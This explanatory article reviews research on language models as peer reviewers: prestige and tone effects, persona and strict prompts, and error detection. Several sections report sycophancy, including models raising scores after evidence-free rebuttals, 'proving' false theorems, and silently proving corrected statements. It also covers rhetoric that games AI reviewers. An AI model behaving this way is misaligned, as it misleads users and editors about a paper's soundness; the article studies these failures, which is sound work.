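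Hedging does not always lower a score, however. Baumann and colleagues found that mostly stylistic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The rewritten papers contained more hedging words and more emphatic words than the originals. Perhaps hedges do little harm when they are scattered through a paper, and lower scores mainly when they weaken its central claims, the sentences that Wang and colleagues changed. Style may not explain the whole gain, since some of the rewritten papers also contained invented results.

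Li and colleagues suspect that models also undervalue papers on negative subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. In their tests, human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract got lower scores, but machine-written papers with more of these words got higher scores, so the words themselves can't be the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that framing matters, because the machine-written abstracts stayed upbeat even about negative subjects.

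This evidence is thin because nobody changed a paper's framing while keeping its content the same, as Wang and colleagues did with hedging. Li and colleagues also point to the human-written papers that the reviewing model kept rejecting after five rounds of revision. Many of these papers were about such subjects. They say human experts valued these papers, but the real ICLR reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted just one.

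Small shifts of a quarter or half a point on a ten-point scale matter more when a model's scores are compressed. If nearly all papers score between 6 and 7, half a point can move a paper past a large share of its competitors. The same shift would matter much less among human scores, where the median was 4.0 for rejected papers and 6.5 for talks in the sample used by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez.

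Confident wording may sway models more in conversation than in the text under review. In another part of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a confident reply that offered no evidence did raise scores.

### Does the authors' institution matter?

Wang and colleagues found that prestige affected scores more than tone did. They added one sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the paper. The sentence attributed the paper to either a world-leading laboratory or a lesser-known institution. The prestigious affiliation raised scores by 0.21 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.29 with GPT-5.1. The lesser-known one lowered them by 0.85 and 0.59, so the penalty was on average about three times as large as the bonus. The penalty affected strong and weak papers alike, and 88% of the papers lost points.

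Alharbi also tested prestige and found no effect. The affiliations appeared on the manuscript, where a reader would normally find them. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for papers with no authors named, 7.44 for papers from highly ranked universities and 7.38 for papers from obscure ones. The other model, Pixtral-Large, averaged 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The affiliations also didn't change how many planted errors the models found. Alharbi had each of the 165 papers reviewed three times under each condition, so the test should have picked up shifts as large as those Wang and colleagues measured.

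The position of the cue may explain the conflict. An affiliation on a manuscript is one line among thousands of words. In a system prompt, it sits among the instructions, so a model could reasonably treat it as an instruction to take the institution into account. Wang and colleagues found some further evidence that text outside the paper can affect the score. A summary that described the research field favorably raised Gemini's scores by 0.16 points but had no clear effect on GPT-5.1's. A negative summary lowered GPT-5.1's scores by 0.31 points but had no clear effect on Gemini's.

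The wording also differed. Wang and colleagues told the models that an institution was little known, whereas Alharbi invented names that sounded like small institutions. A model can't be sure that an unfamiliar name belongs to a place with a poor reputation. This could explain why the obscure affiliations did no harm in Alharbi's test, but not why the famous ones, which were real universities, did no good. However, the bonus that Wang and colleagues found for prestige was small.

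A third possibility is that Alharbi's models were too insensitive to show a bias. They gave about 7 to both clear rejects and clear accepts, and a reviewer whose scores barely respond to a paper's quality may not respond to its authors either. If so, the result is weak evidence about models whose scores do vary with quality. To settle the matter, someone would have to test the same model with the cue on the manuscript and with the cue in the prompt.

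Anyone who wants a model to judge a paper can avoid the problem by removing the authors' names and affiliations from both the paper and the prompt. The prompt is easy to overlook, but it is where Wang and colleagues found that cues about authorship mattered. Introducing the paper as the work of an unknown group restores such a cue, even if the title page has been deleted.

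## Do models give way to the author?

Sycophancy, where the model shifts its judgement towards what the user seems to want, can also make a review too kind. To detect it, a tester has to compare the model's judgements of the same paper with and without a sign of what the user would like to hear. Comparing the model's scores with human scores reveals leniency but isn't enough to detect sycophancy.

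*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a reply sycophantic when the user reveals a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the reply loses some accuracy or independent judgement as a result. The last condition matters in reviewing because authors are sometimes right. If a reviewer complains that a study has no control group and the author points to the control group on page 9, the reviewer should drop the complaint. *FIGS* (2026), a scoring scheme for conversations, therefore counts a reversal under pressure as sycophantic only if the user gave no new reasons. Politeness doesn't count as sycophancy either, since a review can be warm and still say that the main proof fails.

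### How training on approval can cause it

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The chatbots of 2023 are long out of date, but newer work has explained how such a preference could spread through training.

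*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard result. If a model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*) before RLHF, ideal training makes the new probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)), where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favors answers with higher reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 20% of the time before training. If people prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 73% of the time, the usual formula for such comparisons gives agreement a reward 1 point higher. With *β* = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree less than 3% of the time afterwards. The push towards agreement therefore matters most when the model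 is unsure of the answer.

Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, which were the majority. So training on approval can also make a model more willing to correct people. Reviews may be a harder case than factual questions, since few raters can check whether an objection to a proof is right.

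### "Here is my paper"

The simplest cue a user can give is to say that the work is their own. One of Syco-bench's four tests measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user rather than to someone else. Models differed substantially on each test, but a model's result on one test was only weakly related to its results on the others. A model that judges its user's ideas fairly may therefore still give way in an argument.

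Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, in which a model reviews the same technical paper presented once as the user's work and once as a stranger's. Some evidence from simpler tests suggests that models defer less to an opinion introduced with "they believe" than to one introduced with "I believe". The prestige tests by Wang and colleagues changed the authors' institution, which is a different cue from whether the user wrote the paper.

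A cue about authorship could also change a review without changing the number of errors it reports. One rule in *FIGS* covers replies that open with the user's preferred conclusion and mention the problem only later or in a parenthesis. Such a review might praise the paper for six paragraphs before noting that the control group is missing. A test that counted detected errors would give it full credit, but an author who skimmed it could miss the problem.

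### Proving false theorems

A user can also reveal the answer they hope for, since asking a model to prove a theorem implies that the theorem is true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what models do when it is false. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a model turn each into a plausible false statement. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the statements and discarded the weak ones, which left 504. One problem, for example, was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

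GPT-5 offered a proof of a false statement 29.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%. Petrov and colleagues call all these failures sycophancy, but in some the model may simply have missed that the statement was false. On the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions when it had failed to prove the original theorem, and 21.5% when it had succeeded. The 21.5% is better evidence of sycophancy, because the model had enough skill to prove the true version. Asking the same model, as a neutral control, whether each statement was true or false would have helped separate mistakes from sycophancy.

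Another experiment by Petrov and colleagues suggests that pleasing the user is only part of the explanation. They edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have proposed the false theorem itself, then asked it to prove the theorem. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points, whereas it should have fallen if the models had only been deferring to the user. Models may tend to accept whatever is already assumed in the conversation, no matter who said it.

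*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder version with newer models. Each of its 87 false statements comes from the abstract of a research paper posted between February and April 2026, with the statement altered to contradict the paper's result. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. The table gives the share of false statements that each model claimed to prove, next to its score on a separate set of research questions with definite answers.

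| Model | Claimed to prove a false statement | Research questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% |

Mathematical skill doesn't explain all of these differences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of the research questions, but Gemini claimed many more false proofs. GPT-5.5 claimed fewer than half as many as GPT-5.4, so the problem can shrink quickly from one model to the next. These results only run to spring 2026, so the strongest current models may do better.

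In both tests, models were asked for a proof, while an adversarial reviewer is asked to find errors, so the percentages don't measure how often a reviewer would endorse a false theorem. But they show that the wording of a request can be risky. Asking a model to "confirm" or "complete" an argument is much closer to these tests than asking whether the claim is true and what a counterexample would look like.

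Telling the model to check the statement before proving it sometimes helped a great deal, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34 points. But most of the improvement across models came from answers that corrected the statement and proved the corrected version without telling the user that the original was wrong. A user who skimmed such an answer could think the model had proved the original claim.

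### Arguing back

Authors can also dispute a review after reading it. Wang and colleagues tested how models respond, using the same 100 ICLR 2025 papers they used to test tone and prestige. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 first reviewed each paper. A program then wrote a confident reply that contradicted the model's criticisms without new evidence, and the model scored the paper again.

Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points out of 10 with Gemini 2.5 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and 0.65 with GPT-5.1 (0.58 to 0.71), and no score fell. Papers that the conference had chosen for talks gained about as much as papers it had rejected. The article gives the share of papers that gained as 81% in the text but 89% in a figure caption.

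Random variation between readings can't explain this, because it would have lowered some scores. But interpreting the result requires two comparisons that Wang and colleagues don't describe: a second scoring with no reply from the author, and a scoring after a reply that correctly refutes a criticism. The invented figures below show why both matter.

| What the model receives before scoring again | Change for model A | Change for model B |
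|---|---|---|
| Only a request to score the paper again | +0.5 | 0 |
| A confident reply with no evidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| A reply that refutes a criticism | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Both models would produce the result Wang and colleagues found. Model A raises its score whenever someone asks again, gives no extra credit for empty argument, and changes its score a lot in response to evidence. Model B raises its score by the same amount for any reply, so its second score doesn't show whether the author answered the criticism. Controls of this kind are easy to add. A LessWrong post, *Towards a science of evals for sycophancy*, replaced the user's opinion in the prompt with a neutral decoy and found that the extra text alone lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

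Some of the gains may also have been deserved, since some of the models' criticisms were probably wrong. An author who insists, even without evidence, that the model has misunderstood may lead it to recheck the passage and correct its mistake. But this is unlikely to explain gains on more than 80% of papers.

#### How much do human reviewers move?

Human reviewers rarely lower their scores after a reply either. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025 in which 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same after rebuttal, 17% to 23% rose and about 1% fell. The most common change was from 5 to 6. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that 29.7% of overall scores changed in the reviews it examined, usually by half a point.

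The models tested by Wang and colleagues therefore raised their scores unusually often. If 23% of human scores at ICLR rose by one point each, the average gain would be 0.23, about half of what Gemini 2.5 gave for a reply with no evidence. Real rebuttals often contain clarifications or new experiments, so the models compare even less well with human reviewers. But some human reviewers leave their scores unchanged because they never read the rebuttal, which isn't a sign of good judgement.

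Human reviewers respond to more than evidence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that a reviewer's initial score and the average of the other reviewers' scores were among the most important predictors of a changed score, though the author could hardly influence either by the rebuttal stage.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues used models to re-review rejected papers that had been revised in response to model-written reviews. The average score rose by 0.36 points for human-written papers and 0.30 for machine-written ones. Both models in the rebuttal test raised their scores by more than that after an empty reply. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different papers and reviewing models, and the revisions may not have improved the papers much. But if arguing raises a score as much as revising does, a score that rises in conversation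 is poor evidence that the paper is any better.

### When the author is right

A reviewer that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on the rebuttal test, but it would be a bad reviewer because it would never correct its own mistakes. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, come closest to measuring both how often models give up right answers and how often they keep wrong ones. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

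The challenges took several forms. Some came as a follow-up message from the user. In another, the model saw its original answer and the challenge side by side in a single prompt and had to pick the better one. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models switched to the answer given in the challenge.

| Form of the challenge | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one |
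|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Follow-up: "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Formal follow-up with only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |

The blunt "The answer should be C" led the models to correct almost every wrong answer, but also to abandon three-quarters of their right ones. It mostly made them more likely to change an answer, whether right or wrong. With the formal follow-up that gave no reasoning, the models kept most of their right answers but rejected about two-thirds of the valid corrections. They distinguished good challenges from bad ones best with the side-by-side version, where the gap between the two columns was about 25 points, compared with 17 for the blunt message.

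The models did pay some attention to the quality of the argument. When another model graded the reasoning in 319 of these exchanges, the challenges that succeeded were on average slightly better argued than the original answers, and those that failed were worse argued. But the models rarely apologised or said they had been wrong. They tended to drop or change their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer, so a fluent new explanation is not evidence that the change was justified.

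These models are old, and a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a dispute over a paper. But the same trade-off appears in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), whose figures are often quoted as a measure of how easily models give way. Models changed their answers to agree with a challenge in 58.19% of cases. They went from right to wrong in only 14.66% of all cases, and from wrong to right in about 43.5%. An instruction that stopped every change would have blocked about three corrections for each new mistake it prevented. That ratio depends on how often the models were wrong at the start, and a reviewer whose criticisms are mostly correct would have less to gain from changing them.

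Suppose an author disputes 28 criticisms, of which 14 are sound and 14 are mistaken. A reviewer that responded as these models did to follow-ups with full reasoning would withdraw about nine of the mistaken criticisms and six of the sound ones. A stubborn reviewer with the rates in the table's last row would withdraw four or five of the mistaken ones and two of the sound ones. That would leave the author with nine or ten mistaken criticisms, and the author would probably consider the reviewer unreasonable.

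Nobody appears to have measured how telling a model to resist pressure affects its response to valid rebuttals of a review. The false-theorem tests can't answer this alone, because a model that refused to prove anything would get a perfect score. They do offer some hope that a model can resist false claims and still solve genuine problems. GPT-5.5 claimed the fewest false proofs in *Beyond Benchmarks* and also earned 98% of the marks on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so it was not just refusing to give proofs. When Petrov and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good responses to false statements, its rate of false proofs fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, and the share of genuine problems it solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%.

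### Getting a fair second opinion

Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. For a review, the user would give the model the relevant part of the paper, the criticism and the author's answer together, without saying who wrote which, and ask which one the paper supports. The benefit may be modest, and one of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, switched more often when it was shown both positions side by side. But a new session at least removes the earlier argument and any hints about what the user hopes to hear.

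The first prompt needs the same care. "Review this paper" is safer than "review my paper", and the user needn't mention that a journal has accepted it or that the author is confident in the main result. Pretending the paper is a rival's isn't neutral either, since it could make the model harsher for no good reason.

If the author has evidence that answers a criticism, it belongs in the paper. A fresh session can then review the revised version, ideally several times and alongside the old one, because a model's reviews vary even when the text barely changes. A higher score for the revised version may reflect a real improvement. If the score rose only because the author argued with the model, the first score should stand. A criticism should also stand until someone can point to the passage, calculation or data that answers it.

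## Does an "institutional evaluator" framing help?

Some users try to get an honest review by telling the model that it is a senior referee for a leading journal, or that it assesses proposals for a funding agency. Any prompt that gives the model a role is a persona prompt. An institutional evaluator framing is a persona prompt in which the model judges on behalf of a journal, conference, funder or similar body. Such a prompt can produce a lower score and a longer list of faults, but that doesn't necessarily make the review better.

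### The case for the framing

The framing changes whom the model has to satisfy. Training on human approval can teach a model to agree with its user, and the user who uploads a paper is often its author. An editor has no reason to hope the paper is good and would be embarrassed to publish a wrong one, so even a sycophantic model would have to look for flaws to please an editor.

A role may also bring out useful habits. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, so models have probably been trained on many thousands of them. Mentioning a journal referee could make a model more likely to write like a reviewer, questioning controls and overstated claims, and less likely to write like a friendly colleague. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest roles or give examples of them in their guides for users and developers.

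The framing can also give the model information it lacks, because the prompt can state the standard to apply. Leading conferences reject most submissions, so a model that gives the average one 7 out of 10 is not applying their standard.

These arguments have weaknesses. Imitating referees helps only if referees are good at finding errors, and those in the *BMJ* trial missed most of the major ones. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on real conference reviews and still found almost no planted errors. A high bar is also only partly about correctness, since a journal can reject a correct paper for being dull or outside its scope. The argument about pleasing the editor is the most plausible of the three, but nobody seems to have tested it on papers.

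### Finding more flaws without judging better

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might start finding more flaws. Researchers developed it in the 1950s to study how well people detect faint signals, such as a blip on a radar screen. Applied to reviewing, it assumes that each paper raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that flawed papers raise more on average than sound ones. The levels overlap, because some sound papers look more dubious than some flawed ones. The reviewer flags every paper that raises suspicion above a threshold.

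Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The threshold is

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

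and a lower *c* means that the reviewer flags papers more readily.

In an invented test, a model reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound papers, first with a neutral prompt and then with a harsh one.

| | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sound papers flagged | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| z(detection rate) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
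| Discrimination, d′ | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Threshold, c | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Correct verdicts | 130 of 200 | 135 of 200 |

With the harsh prompt, the model caught 20 more flawed papers but was no better at telling flawed papers from sound ones. If it had kept the discrimination it showed with the neutral prompt and lowered its threshold until it caught 60 flawed papers, it would have flagged about 22 sound ones. With the harsh prompt it flagged 25, a small difference that could easily be chance, since a test of this size can measure a change in d′ only to within about ±0.55.

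Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because the number of correct verdicts rose from 130 to 135. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about models that check other models' recommendations.

A harsh prompt can still be the right choice if missing a flaw does much more harm than a false alarm. How much more harm it must do depends on how common flaws are. If 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed, the harsh prompt in the example catches 20 more of them and wrongly flags 135 more sound papers. An author checking a proof before submission might accept that many false alarms, but an editor who rejects every flagged paper should not.

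### What selectivity instructions do to scores

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares an institutional framing with a neutral prompt and measures both detection and false alarms. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions with each of ten prompts and compared its scores with each paper's average human score.

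Five of the prompts formed an increasingly institutional series. The first contained the conference's review form, and the next two added its reviewer guidelines and its rules on conduct and ethics. The fourth added guidance for area chairs on being selective, including an instruction to choose the lower rating when undecided. The fifth gave typical scores from past years and told the model to lower its first rating, usually by about one point. The other five used a slightly different form and varied the tone or depth of the review.

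The table shows seven of the ten. The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the papers matched the human ordering.

| Prompt | Average score relative to humans | Average error, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review form | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| With guidelines and conduct rules | +1.40 | 1.53 | 0.399 |
| With area chair guidance | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
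| With past scores and a downward adjustment | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |
| Balanced tone | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Critical tone | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | +1.36 | 1.50 | 0.415 |

The area chair guidance removed almost all of the model's leniency, but the model ranked the papers no better than before. Its average error fell from 1.53 to 0.94 points only because its scores were lower overall. Keeping the earlier prompt and subtracting 1.4 from every score would have worked about as well, with an average error of about 0.92 if the errors are normally distributed.

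The guidelines and conduct rules barely affected severity, so the institutional setting alone didn't make the model strict. Severity changed a lot when the prompt specified how selective to be and what to do when in doubt. A vaguer instruction may not work as well. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was very lenient although it was instructed to apply high standards, but that was a different model.

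The critical tone also lowered the scores without improving the ranking, and on soundness it made the ranking much worse. The soundness score, which the model gave separately on a four-point scale, is the closest of its scores to an adversarial verdict. Changing from a balanced to a critical tone lowered the average soundness score from 0.23 points above the human reviewers' to 0.08 below, and the rank correlation fell from 0.348 to 0.229. With only four possible scores, a harsher model may give the same score to papers it would otherwise have separated.

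Qin and colleagues did not measure whether the model found particular errors. If a prompt helped the model find fatal flaws that the human reviewers had missed, the rank correlation might stay the same or even fall. Every prompt also included a conference review form, so the study compares degrees of institutional framing and has no condition without it.

#### Strict prompts on five newer models

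Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested more models with a standard conference prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The team had rewritten 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in different styles while trying to keep the science the same. The table gives each model's average score for the rewritten papers.

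| Model | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Change | Rank correlation between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.70 | 6.52 | −1.18 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.98 | 4.75 | −2.23 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.37 | 4.43 | −1.94 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.45 | 4.76 | −0.69 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.97 | 4.21 | −0.76 | 0.94 |

The same strict wording lowered scores by about 0.7 points with GPT-5.5 and 2.2 with Qwen, so a score from a "strict" review is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. The papers' ranking changed much less than their scores, especially with GPT-5.5 and Claude. The correlations use scores averaged over many versions of each paper, and single reviews would probably agree less.

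The strict prompt also failed to produce the one improvement in judgement that it explicitly asked for. With the standard prompt, rewrites that emphasised a paper's existing evidence scored 0.46 points higher, on average across the models, than rewrites that played it down. With the strict prompt the gap was 0.72, although Li and colleagues found no consistent change across all the models and styles of rewriting. *Style over Substance?* (2026) similarly reports that, in preliminary tests, changing the reviewer prompt did not change the direction or significance of the effects of writing style on AI reviewers' scores.

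#### Verdicts that follow the prompt

Sometimes the prompt determines the verdict almost completely, so the score carries no information about the paper. *Gen-Review* (2025) describes a collection of model-written reviews, some prompted to be negative and others positive. Every review prompted to be negative recommended rejection, usually with a score of 4, while those prompted to be positive almost always gave an 8 or a 9.

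Telling a model to be strict is subtler than telling it to be negative, but it can also change many verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. When the rubric's wording changed from strict to lenient, between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as the new wording implied. Borderline cases flipped more often, but at least 30% of the clear ones flipped too.

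A long, detailed prompt can make a model stricter even if it doesn't mention strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the rate of lenient verdicts fell from 81.3% with the most basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. A prompt that describes a journal and its standards is normally longer than one that doesn't, so if it produces a harsher review, the cause may be the extra detail rather than the journal framing.

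### What expert roles change

Multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of whether a role improves judgement, because being harsh doesn't help a model pick the right answer. Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School gave six models 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. They asked every question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts named no role, while others told the model it was a world-class expert in a field, a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

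No expert role reliably improved the results. On the science questions, the only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which was probably a quirk of that model. On the other test, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only one of the six models to gain significantly from any expert role. It improved modestly with five of the roles, including by 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Matching the expert's field to the question didn't generally help either.

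Some roles hurt performance. o4-mini did worse on the science questions in all three low-knowledge roles. When the role was an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of the 25 attempts at a question on average, usually citing a lack of expertise. A model told to review as an economist might likewise decline to judge a paper's chemistry, even though it has some knowledge of the subject.

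These models are now old, and answering a question is a narrower task than reviewing a paper. A reviewer also has to decide where to look, and a role might help with that even if it adds no knowledge. But the result counts against the idea that calling a model an expert gives it access to expertise it otherwise wouldn't use.

#### Reviews that sound more expert

Roles clearly change how an answer reads. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles drawn from a set of 38. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The best method of choosing a role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The accuracy score (4.05 to 4.01) and the overall average (4.39 to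 4.38) barely changed.

The answers with roles were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. They did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. An objection to a paper is mostly an explanation of what is wrong, so a role could make it harder to check. A role could also make the objection more persuasive, since readers may take technical language as a sign that the reviewer understands the subject.

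#### Roles that make reviews kinder

A prestigious role doesn't always make a model stricter. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models review machine-learning papers with no role and then as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate and an industry expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 53.5% more scores of 8 out of 10 as a professor than with no role, and 57.7% more as a PhD student. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51.3%, as an industry expert, and DeepSeek-V3's largest was 20.5%. These increases are relative. If 20% of a model's scores were 8s, a 53.5% increase would raise that share to about 31%.

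The role also changed what the models wrote about. As an industry expert, GPT-4o mentioned scalability and real-world use more, and Claude wrote more about applications. This could help someone who wants a particular kind of criticism. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether any role made the criticisms more accurate, and the scores show that a user can't assume a role will correct a model's leniency. A professor who refereed for a prestigious journal might be stricter than a professor with no stated employer, but *PeerCheck* did not test that combination.

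#### A harsh evaluator at the University of Idaho

A wider spread of scores can easily look like better judgement, as a small trial shows. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton used GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, to rate explanations that four models had written for 400 sentiment-analysis results (classifications of a text as positive, neutral or negative). The first ratings were almost all high, although the prompt already asked for very critical evaluations. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be "harsh but fair". The scores fell and spread out, and an editor's note presents this as the judge finding flaws it had missed before.

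Nobody checked whether those flaws were real. Overton had chosen the four models partly because they differed in how well they did the underlying task, which allows a rough check, though a model can classify a text correctly and explain it badly. Command A did the task best and Gemma 3 did it worst, but Command A's average score over the nine criteria was only 0.02 points higher on a five-point scale with the original prompt and 0.04 higher with the harsh one. GPT-OSS, which had done the task well, fell from just above both to just below both. The extra spread therefore did little to rank the better models higher, and the harsh prompt changed the scores without clearly improving them.

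#### Prompts with several ingredients

Many reviewing prompts combine a role with other instructions. An influential early example is the reviewer in *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 system by Lu and colleagues that wrote machine-learning papers and then reviewed them. Its prompt described the model as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, with instructions to be critical and cautious, and to give bad scores and reject the paper if unsure. The last instruction sets a threshold for rejection, so any severity in the reviews could come from it rather than from the role or the venue.

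Some users take the prompt from a real institution. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes scoring articles with the instructions given to evaluators in the UK's national research assessment, slightly reworded for a chatbot. The instructions define quality as rigour, originality and significance. They are suitable for imitating that assessment, but only rigour is central to an adversarial review, since an unoriginal paper can still be correct.

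### Telling the model what to check

Assigning a role leaves the model to infer what a good referee would do, while an instruction can specify a task, such as comparing every number in the abstract with the tables. The evidence for such instructions is considerably better than that for roles.

In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, even the one-sentence prompt told the model to write "as if you were a journal referee". With that role, three leading models found between 11.9% and 60.5% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers. The role therefore didn't turn weak reviewers into strong ones, but it may have helped each model a little, since nobody ran the prompt without it. The long prompt contained detailed instructions on what to check. The table gives the percentage of errors found with each prompt.

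| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

The weakest model improved the most, gaining 40 points on the machine-learning papers. Perhaps GPT-5.5 already made many of the right checks without instructions and the other models did not. Claude Code, which can run programs, gained 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. It read the astrophysics papers and replied without running any calculations when given the short prompt, but wrote 21 longer programs to check them when given the detailed one.

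GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the full prompt in astrophysics, but that seems to be partly because the prompt was too long. A concise version raised its detection rate there to 68.9%, about 8 points higher than with either of the other prompts. On the machine-learning papers, its detection rate with the concise version was 76.1%, somewhat lower than with the full one. A user can probably get most of the benefit without writing thousands of words.

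#### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

Higher detection could still come from a lower threshold for objecting, so the objections to the clean copies matter here too. The detailed prompt had mixed effects on the share of objections that were wrong. In astrophysics, that share fell from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude Opus. In machine learning, it rose for all three models. For Claude Code, the share fell in both fields.

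This figure is a share of objections, so it can't be used to calculate d′, which requires the share of sound papers wrongly flagged. But in one case the counts suggest better judgement. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 17 percentage points more of the machine-learning errors, while its objections to the clean copies fell by almost half and its wrong objections fell slightly. A lower threshold for objecting would have increased all three. The small drop in wrong objections could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model found more errors by objecting to everything.

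Alharbi tested a much shorter instruction. One prompt asked for an ordinary review, and another added a sentence telling the model to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, claims about figures against the images, and references to figures and tables against their content. Overall detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Qwen's detection rate rose from 11% to 22% with the text alone and from 6% to 16% with the figures included. Pixtral's rose from 18% to 25% with the text alone and from 14% to 25% with the figures included, so the figures no longer reduced its detection rate with the added sentence.

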